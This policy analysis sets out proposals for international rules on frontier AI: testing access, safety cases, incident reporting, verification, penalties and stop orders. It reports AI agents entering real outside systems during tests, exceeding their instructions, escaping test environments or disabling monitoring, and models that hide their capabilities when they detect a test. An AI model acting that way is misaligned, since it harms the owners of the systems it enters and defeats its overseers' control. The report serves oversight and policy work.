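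Outside auditors would assess these controls, and senior leaders would have to be satisfied with the risk before a test began. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Checking the network settings before each run would probably have caught the fault behind Anthropic's three incidents.

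The UK's AI Security Institute made similar changes after its own agents acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyberattack tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The institute had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. An air-gapped test is safer but therefore less realistic, and a model may more easily detect that it is a test. The monitored gateway in the American guidance is a reasonable compromise if the test needs a connection.

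*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents a broader set of ten principles for managing agents, grouped into three stages. The report came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all in a personal capacity, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

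| Stage | Principles | What they mean in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability | The agent has only the access it needs, and people can trace and review its actions |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability | Testers check the agent before use, try to manipulate it, and see how it behaves among other agents |
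| Operation | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight | People can follow what the agent is doing, and can step in and stop it |

Casper and Mindermann warn that although engineers already have tools for applying some of these principles, managing many interacting agents is still a research problem. They also judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. If they are right, governments can require basic containment without waiting for more research.

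### Who should be able to stop a model

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 12 October, sets out what the institute thinks developers should do. It argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that dangers now appear while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not trying to impose requirements.

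Five weeks later, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for legal requirements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or give access to models before release. It also leaves nobody able to act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The MPs had heard that companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them.

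The House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and legal powers to examine models. It wants a new law and a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, block a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The committee recognises that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies beyond the reach of British law, and has asked for evidence on a global convention.

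*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of a model, its information security and its management whenever a developer uses more than a set amount of computing power to train it. An international network of institutes would oversee the audits and could itself pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

There is a good argument for keeping institutes separate from regulators. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* presents ideas that had notable support, but not consensus, at a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, held during the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law. One was that institutes get early access to models because companies do not see them as adversaries, and that enforcement powers would damage this relationship. Regulators have legal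 powers but often lack the expertise to use them. The Future Society therefore recommends formal channels between the two.

This argument is weaker if the law requires companies to give the institute access, because access would no longer depend on their goodwill. But engineers may still speak more freely to a tester who cannot punish their employer. A separate regulator seems the better choice, if it must respond to the institute's warnings within a fixed time.

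### Which incidents to count

The American agencies introduced a definition of a "control incident" that a treaty could borrow with one change. In a control incident, an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. A near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The AI system is the source of the harm in these incidents, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target.

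The word "uninstructed" excludes agents that obey an attacker. Suppose someone hides a command on a web page, and an agent reads it and steals a hospital's records. The National Law Review explains that the agencies would not count this as primarily a control incident, although the hospital loses the same records as it would if the agent had acted uninstructed. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify because its testers had told the models to attack a computer, but the models entered real computers they had not been told to attack. A treaty could avoid these disputes by basing the duty to report on what happened to the victim and leaving the cause to the investigation.

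The proposals differ on whether reporting near misses should be compulsory. The Future Society would require reports of severe incidents but provide voluntary channels for near misses, to avoid overwhelming authorities with reports. The Commons committee wants compulsory reporting of both. The British government has promised changes to its cybersecurity bill that would cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

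To improve the response to incident reports, the experts at the Athens meeting also proposed regular drills to test response plans, and protection from competition law so that developers could warn one another about dangerous failures. The Future Society adds that if nobody has the power to act on reports, requiring them only gets incidents documented faster.

### Where the proposals agree and disagree

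| Proposal | Voluntary or mandatory | Use before release | Who is in charge | How to set limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's best practice | Voluntary | Covered | The institute, working with developers | Best practice first, perhaps formal standards later |
| US agencies' ten practices | Voluntary | Main focus | Company leaders, with outside auditors | Leaders judge whether the risk is acceptable |
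| Scientists' letter | Immediate action by developers, then formal oversight | Covered | A new international body | Common containment standards |
| Commons committee | Mandatory | Covered | A new national regulator | Ministers define unacceptable risks |
| Singapore principles | Not a policy proposal, but calls for accountability | Covered | Responsibility shared among developers, customers and cloud companies | Principles, with practices of varying maturity |
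| Athens report | Mandatory for severe incidents, voluntary for near misses | Confidential records for regulators | Mostly existing bodies, with better links between them | Duties that increase with severity |
| Conditional treaty | Mandatory | Covered above the threshold | A network of institutes | A computing threshold, open to revision |

The consensus on use before release is the most useful for negotiators, because the American agencies and supporters of a binding treaty both share it. A rule that began only at release would now conflict with all seven.

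The choice between a new international body and existing ones matters less at first, because a new body could take years to set up, while the institutes' network and national cyber agencies already have staff. The Future Society recommends "interoperability rather than uniformity", meaning that national systems should be able to exchange information without being identical. An incident registry could begin within these existing bodies and move to a new one later.

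### An illustrative testing clause

The next three clauses are illustrations based on these proposals, and nobody has formally put them forward. The numbers are starting points for negotiation, and penalties would need separate provisions.

> A developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must give two government AI institutes, one at home and one in another member country, 30 days of working access before it sells the model or connects it to outside systems. Its home government must permit this access. The institutes must test the model for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities and for a tendency to exceed its instructions. They must send their results to all member governments within ten working days and keep full logs for each other to inspect. Anyone who tests the model, including an institute, must keep it off the internet or use a gateway that a separate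 team monitors.

The precedent for testing by two institutes is the American and British testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The EU's rules for bank tests are a precedent for fixing the dates while letting testers update the attacks. The sentence about the home government is included because the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving the British institute early access to models until 11 October 2026.

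The main burden on a developer is the time testing takes. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026. Testing each for 30 days would have taken up 90 days of those four months, although the tests could overlap with each other and with the company's own checks. Developers would also need staff to support the examiners, and the institutes would need far more computing power and people than most of them have.

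The clause would miss dangerous models that took less computing power to train and models from countries outside the agreement. A model that recognised it was being tested could also hide its capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK institute has itself said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Passing the tests should therefore not give a developer an automatic right to release a model.

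### An illustrative assurance clause

Someone has to argue what test results mean, and the people proposing rules disagree about who that should be. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests clear enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether a model enables people without expertise to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed an AI treaty, would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety.

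A treaty should require developers to prove that their AI systems are safe, because developers hold most of the evidence. If a government instead had to prove that a system was dangerous, it would need the developer's cooperation.

A developer must give its national regulator a safety case for a frontier model at three points: before it begins cyberattack tests, before its staff use the model for ordinary work, and before release. The regulator decides which safety claims the developer must defend. An independent auditor with access to the original logs must state in writing whether the evidence supports those claims. The regulator has ten working days to object. If an assumption in the safety case turns out to be false, the developer must tell the regulator within three working days and stop the affected activity until it has submitted a new case.

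OpenAI already does something similar. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it divides its work into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The EU's code of practice is a precedent for sending a regulator a full report on each model. The clause starts with the tests because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing.

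As proof, the auditor would need logs that the developer could not secretly alter. OpenAI has recommended storing agents' records so that each file can be written once and never changed, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Three reviews of ten working days each add six weeks per model if the developer has to wait for each one. OpenAI says that its own safety cases and stricter evidence requirements slow its releases, but it does not say by how much. It also says it has paused internal training and held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. This suggests that at least one leading developer can tolerate some delay, though OpenAI chose the delay itself and can shorten it if a competitor moves ahead.

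The clause would miss dangers that nobody thought to include among the safety claims. It also relies on a method that is still immature. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged the difficulty of making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Unlike an aircraft wing, whose failures engineers understand, an AI model can fail in different ways as it gains new abilities. A regulator should therefore treat an accepted safety case as permission for the next stage only.

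### An illustrative reporting clause

> Anyone who trains, tests or operates a frontier model must report three events, whether or not they cause harm: an AI agent enters an outside system without the owner's permission; an agent disables its monitoring or escapes its test environment; or someone steals the model's weights. The reporting party must send a first report to the national contact point and the owner of any affected system within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the event happened, or within 24 hours if it is continuing or could spread. The contact point must alert the government of any other affected country within 12 hours. A full report, with logs, the probable cause and the number of test runs searched, is due within 30 days. Developers must search the logs of their agents' test runs for such events at least once a month.

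The staged deadlines follow the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules. The clause goes further than the Athens report by requiring three kinds of near miss to be reported, but it leaves reporting of other near misses voluntary. "Anyone who tests" would include a government institute or a contractor such as Anthropic's testing partner. The monthly search would probably have revealed the Medicare break-in by mid-July instead of on 11 August.

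A first report should cost little, since it contains only what the company already knows. The searches and the staff on call around the clock would cost more. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, based on about a year of records. A separate report for each would have meant about two a week from one company. A national cyber agency could handle that many reports, but a small AI office might not be able to.

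The clause would miss break-ins that leave no clear trace in the developer's logs, and gradual harms with no single event to report, such as a chatbot worsening its users' mental health. If a criminal runs a published model on private computers, nobody with a reason to obey the clause would know what the model had done.

### Whether detailed rules age too quickly

The computing threshold in the testing clause is the detail most likely to go out of date. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ by early 2030. It would be just as dangerous but fall well below the threshold.

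Miotti and Wasil propose that treaty members meet at least once a year to revise the computing threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study such thresholds, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. Neither schedule is practical if national parliaments must ratify each change.

The usual reply is that a treaty can set the duties and leave the methods to technical standards that experts revise often. The UK is planning a similar approach for its G20 presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, based on human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment and public benefit. The AI Security Institute is expected to publish draft international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami this month, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards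 as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Negotiators would still have to decide which details belong in the treaty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is useful here because it separates questions on which scientists disagree from practices that experts agree on but developers have not adopted properly. Limiting an agent's access to what it needs is an established security practice, so a treaty could require it now. Nobody can reliably stop a model from recognising a test, so the method for dealing with that should stay in a standard.

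Under this division, the people who write the standards could make a duty meaningless by approving an easy test, and many of the people with enough expertise to write them work for the companies that would be tested. The treaty should therefore set minimum terms that no standard can weaken, such as the 30 days of access, the reporting deadlines and the right to see complete logs.

An agreement also needs a way to adopt revisions quickly. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the change binds every member without new ratification. An AI agreement could use the same procedure for its computing threshold, but the United States and China might refuse to be outvoted. In that case, a threshold that expired unless members renewed it would at least force them to review it.

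### Whether they favour large firms

A fixed cost is harder for a small company to bear than for a large one. If meeting all three clauses cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01 percent for one earning $50 billion. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which supports incident reporting, warned the British government against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness".

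In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think American rules on AI that automates AI research should not put more cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulatory system that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. The first concern is a reason to make the clauses binding on everyone, since a voluntary standard slows only the companies that follow it. The second is harder to address, because only large developers can afford to send experts to every standards meeting.

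The computing threshold exempts most small companies from the testing clause. A chip that could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of its capacity, would need about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, the computing alone would cost about $140 million. A company that can pay for this can probably pay $5 million for safety checks. The calculation is rough. The cost will also fall as chips improve, which is another reason to revise the threshold.

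The assurance and reporting clauses apply to frontier models without a computing threshold, so they could cover a smaller company that adapts someone else's model. Exempting companies with low revenue would be a mistake, because a stolen or badly contained model is no safer when it comes from a small company. Governments could instead provide free testing, a standard template for safety cases and a shared service for searching logs. They could fund these with a levy that rises with the computing power a developer uses, so the largest companies would pay most of the cost.

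## Checking and enforcing an agreement

The three illustrative clauses contain no penalties and few ways to catch a developer that ignores them. American officials who review foreign investment have to solve both problems in their agreements with private companies, and one of these officials has applied their test to AI.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can let a foreign purchase go ahead on conditions that protect national security, such as keeping the new owners away from sensitive data. By law, these conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Council on Foreign Relations), Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the committee, applies these criteria to September's White House Accord. In the accord, the companies state that they "believe" each of them "should"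 adopt controls. Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because they would make a violation impossible to prove. He also thinks companies will slow down for safety only if the consequences of violations outweigh the gains from racing ahead.

Even a well-drafted condition needs people to check it. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements in 2025 but made only 40 site visits, down from 79 the year before, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. At most about one agreement in six could have received a visit.

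### Why a missing report is hardest to detect

The four criteria give different results for the three duties.

| | Testing | Assurance | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Finds dangerous abilities, unless the model hides them | Exposes weak arguments, but only about the claims in the safety case | Warns victims and governments, though often after the attack has ended |
| Verifiable | The institutes know whether they had 30 days of access | The regulator knows whether a safety case arrived, and an auditor can check it against the logs | Outsiders may not know that there was anything to report |
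| Monitorable | Easy for products on sale, harder for models that only staff use | Someone has to watch for assumptions that stop being true | Someone has to keep searching the logs |
| Enforceable | The regulator can block the release | The regulator can refuse permission for the next stage | The regulator can fine the company, but only if the incident comes to light |

If a company skips a required test, the institutes can tell because they never receive the model they were expecting. But a company that conceals an incident looks the same to them as one that had none, and the victim may not notice the incident either, as was the case with Services Australia.

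Random inspections would not help much. Anthropic found its three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs. An inspector who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance. Inspectors would therefore need software that searches every run for signs of an intrusion, and a way to confirm that the company had handed over every run.

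An agreement can require companies to report regularly on their log searches, even when they found nothing, and to have a senior executive sign each report. A company that hid an incident would then have to lie in writing, which is easier to punish than an omission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests collecting signatures from at least five employees in different divisions. Five people would find it harder than one to keep an incident secret, although all five could honestly sign if none of them had seen it.

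### Three levels of verification

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) divides verification into three levels. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from companies including Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The report shows that Chinese experts are willing to discuss checks on companies' promises, though it does not represent the Chinese government's position.

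The first level is a review of commitments and records. If a developer has promised to test every new version, an examiner compares the list of versions with the test reports. The World Internet Conference wants the records to state who assessed the system, what they covered, which risks remained and when the next review is due. This kind of review is inexpensive, but it relies mostly on records the developer writes.

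At the second level, examiners check how the model or the whole system behaves. They might give an agent a task and see whether it stays within its permissions. This can expose false records, but only for the systems that examiners are allowed to see. A model may also behave better than usual if it detects the test.

The third level uses technical means, which the World Internet Conference recommends only exploring for now. One is hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement identifying the software it is running. An inspector can check the signature remotely without reading the software. Another is a privacy-preserving audit, in which an agreed program examines confidential files inside a sealed computer and releases only the answer to a question such as "Did any run contact an outside address?" Both methods cover only the chips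 and files that a company has declared. The parties also have to trust the hardware, which is a problem when one side's companies design most of the advanced chips.

Behavioural tests are little help in checking compliance with the duty to report incidents, because a test run today cannot show what an agent did months ago. Reporting depends on records and on technical means of showing that they are complete.

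Many governments are not ready to receive such evidence. The World Internet Conference used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess 24 countries. Only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and only seven had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises.

### Finding forbidden research

Some people want an agreement to limit AI development itself, which would be harder to verify. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous advances until developers could make them safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft would control both AI chips and research, because better algorithms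 can produce a stronger model from the same chips.

In his later paper, Scher examines how inspectors could find the forbidden research. He cites an estimate that developers created around half of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing power of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. Eight of these chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Inspectors have a better chance of detecting later experiments. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so developers have to test them on far more chips, and a large data centre is difficult to hide.

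Scher lists 28 mechanisms, though he says five are not verification in the usual sense. They range from resident auditors to sting operations, and several have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, but no government has ever used that right. Legal powers of inspection may therefore do little if governments fear the political consequences of using them.

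AI could make compliance with an agreement easier or harder to check. Software could read a company's code and report only breaches, which would protect trade secrets. But if AI systems do most of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, so inspectors have fewer to interview.

Perfect detection may not be necessary. Scher expects that banning frontier research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of the previous level, because most companies and investors obey the law. He calls this estimate speculative. Even so large a reduction would not reassure a government that feared one well-funded secret project.

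### When limits could end

Governments may refuse to accept open-ended limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The treaties mostly dealt with how a single country could leave.

The most relevant conditions for relaxing limits are the hardest to verify. "When scientists know how to control superintelligence" describes the right goal, but governments could argue for years about whether scientists had reached it. A fixed date would avoid that dispute, but it might arrive before the technology is safe, and companies could spend the waiting period preparing to race. Finke recommends combining the two by setting limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the safety conditions for relaxing them.

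He would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest frontier data centre built so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond. If construction gets faster, the notice period should be shorter.

An end date is less necessary for testing and reporting duties than for a limit on development, because companies can keep building under these duties. But the duties do need a withdrawal clause that a government cannot use to escape an investigation. The agreement could state that a departing country must still report any incident that happened while it was a member.

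### Rewarding people who report a breach

Whistleblowers can reveal what log searches miss, including a decision to stop searching. Scher puts them first among his ways of finding secret projects. There is good evidence from corporate fraud that employees help expose wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, compared with 7 percent for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to come forward, although healthcare differs in other ways too and the study could not include undiscovered frauds.

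The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. A percentage-based reward works only if the penalties are large. Thirty percent of California's maximum fine of $1 million is $300,000, which might not compensate an AI engineer for losing a career and a large shareholding. A fixed minimum reward would avoid this problem.

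Europe relies more on protecting whistleblowers than on rewarding them. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that two-thirds of the US Congress, enough to override a presidential veto, might support protection for AI whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports.

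An employee who reports a breach to a foreign government might face prosecution for spying. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A less drastic option is to let employees report to an international secretariat and have every member promise not to punish them for it. The promise would be most valuable in countries where courts are independent enough to enforce it, but whistleblowers are probably in most danger elsewhere.

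### Fines

National laws already contain the most usable penalties. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's maximum, and up to $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

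For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about ten minutes of sales, while a fine of 3 percent of revenue is $1.5 billion. A fine also has to be large enough to make up for the chance of escaping it. If regulators discover one concealed incident in ten, a $1 million fine costs a company an average of $100,000 per concealed incident, which many managers would pay to avoid a scandal.

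A large fine gives a company more reason to contest what the law means. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses one weakness in the Act, which defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems but places this reporting duty on the developers of models. The institute argues that courts should look beyond the law's wording to its purpose, because a narrow reading would leave regulators without the information they need. A treaty could remove the doubt by naming both models and systems.

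An international agreement could require every member to set a minimum penalty, perhaps as a share of revenue. Otherwise a developer might move its headquarters to the member with the smallest fines.

### Lawsuits and government contracts

Victims can sue a developer without waiting for a regulator. On the day of the White House Accord, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Even a voluntary promise can have legal effects. Londono points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company that breaks its public commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has since opened an investigation into several AI companies and that a White House task force is considering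 how existing liability law applies to them.

Liability can back up weak rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposed American framework under which the government would have to test models before release but could not block them. If the testers missed their deadline, a developer could release its model anyway. The institute concludes that much would depend on whether developers were liable for severe harm, without a blanket exemption. But courts usually award damages for harm, so they would offer little remedy for a near miss, and the victims of a catastrophe might never collect damages from a bankrupt developer.

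Governments can also refuse to buy from a company that breaks the rules. The World Internet Conference suggests using safety commitments and verification records in public procurement. A government can do this quickly by writing the condition into its next contract, but this power is easy to misuse. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. The government had used its buying power to punish a company for keeping a restriction, so an agreement that relies on procurement should specify which breaches justify exclusion.

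### Certifying countries

An international body would struggle to inspect every AI developer, but it could check whether each country supervises its own developers. Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed such a system in 2023, drawing on civil aviation. An international AI organisation would certify jurisdictions whose laws and regulators met a common standard. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to sell advanced chips to that jurisdiction.

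Aviation shows how restricting market access can put pressure on a government. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, which gave them a strong reason to press their government for reform. Mexico changed its law and regained the higher rating in September 2023.

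Under certification, governments with legal power over AI developers would handle daily supervision. Because a certified regulator's tests could count in every country, certification could also answer one of the questions about a UN convention that Biometric Update considers unresolved: whether one country would recognise another's evaluations.

The aviation model depends on controlling airports, and AI has no close equivalent. A customer can use a foreign model over the internet or download its weights. Border officials also cannot tell whether a car's designers used a model from an uncertified country. Members could more realistically restrict sales to large businesses, along with cloud services and chips. The larger problem is that few countries have the power to refuse American AI. In aviation, the United States could downgrade Mexico's safety rating because Mexican airlines needed American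 passengers.

### The power to order a stop

The US directive of June 2026 is the clearest example so far of a government stopping a frontier model. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the treasury secretary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

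The company disputed the danger, arguing that other available models had the same abilities and that cyber defenders routinely used them. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A White House official said the government had begged the company for hours to cooperate before resorting to export controls.

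The order's legal basis was doubtful. Export law covers software that leaves the country or that a foreigner receives, but a person who types a question into a model on an American server receives only the answer. An Anthropic customer challenged the order in court on 23 June. The order was also hard to reconcile with the president's own policy. Ten days earlier, he had signed an executive order that, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

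The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers could not learn what would have satisfied the government.

The episode shows that a government can stop a model within hours if the developer runs it on its own servers. It also shows why the power to stop a model needs rules. Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with limited emergency powers, whose findings allies could eventually recognise. The Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. An agreement could require a stop order to identify the danger, expire after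 two weeks unless an independent test confirmed that danger, and come with a warning to governments that depend on the model.

The order should also be as narrow as the danger allows. If a bypass affects only cyberattack tasks, the developer might be able to block those tasks and leave the rest of the model running. A company that expects a worldwide shutdown whenever it reports a weakness has a strong reason not to report one.

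### How states have kept duties to notify

For decades, governments have had binding duties to warn each other about nuclear accidents and disease. Soviet authorities did not tell other countries about the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Two days later, detectors at a Swedish power plant picked up the fallout, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening. By September, states had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a government to notify affected countries "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident could send significant radiation across a border, but it sets no penalty for failing to do so.

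In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no government has reported an accident that would explain the cloud. The levels in Europe were too low to threaten health, so Russia might not have had a duty to notify even if the cloud came from Mayak. But the case shows that a state can stay silent with few consequences when the evidence against it is incomplete.

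The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 parties, require a government that discovers an unusual outbreak to assess whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of its assessment. The WHO can also use unofficial reports, and a government must give an initial reply within 24 hours if the WHO asks about one.

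The WHO needed that power at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 it learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public reports. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, after the deadline. The regulations gave the WHO no way to punish China for the delay.

Governments that report promptly can suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary travel restrictions, but the WHO cannot stop countries from imposing them.

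The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* recommends reporting AI incidents within 72 hours and compares this deadline with practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. EU aviation law does set a 72-hour deadline for many reports, but the nuclear and public health duties between states require faster reporting. This supports a 24-hour deadline for AI incidents that could spread.

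The WHO's right to ask questions is the most useful of these precedents for AI. An international contact point with the same right could have questioned every member government after the Hugging Face attack, and others could have seen which governments missed the deadline to reply. This right matters more for AI than for nuclear accidents, because there is no network of detectors that can pick up a break-in in another country, as there is for radiation.

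### States that stay out

Every method described so far works better among members of an agreement than against outsiders. President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety within days of agreeing to the incident channel, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

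Threats might bring a government into negotiations, but they are a poor way to obtain honest incident reports, which depend on cooperation that inspectors can only partly check. Reporting duties also do not lock in any country's relative position in AI development, so China has less reason to refuse them than to refuse limits on development. Negotiators could begin with a reporting agreement and leave those limits for later.

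Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has proposed a similar sequence. In September he called for a UN framework convention on AI safeguards that would begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports, according to Biometric Update. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting negotiations.

### Models that anyone can download

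Models with published weights, which their developers can no longer monitor or withdraw, are too widely used to leave out of an agreement. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. He lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that use Chinese models, and warns that a ban would be costly.

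The testing and assurance duties can still apply to an open model before publication, the last point at which a regulator can prevent its release. The safety case would have to assume that someone will remove the model's safeguards. After publication, the reporting duty can cover companies that run the model for others, since they keep logs and can suspend customers, but not people who run it privately. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, which would narrow this gap at the frontier, though older open models would remain in circulation.

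### State secrets

Governments will probably insist on exempting military AI. The World Internet Conference leaves it out of its assessment, and the nuclear convention makes notification of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. If a government can classify any model as military after an accident, it could use the exemption to avoid its obligations. An agreement could require governments to register exempt projects in advance, in a sealed list that inspectors open only after an incident. It could also apply the duty to warn regardless of who owned the agent, because the victim needs the same information either way.

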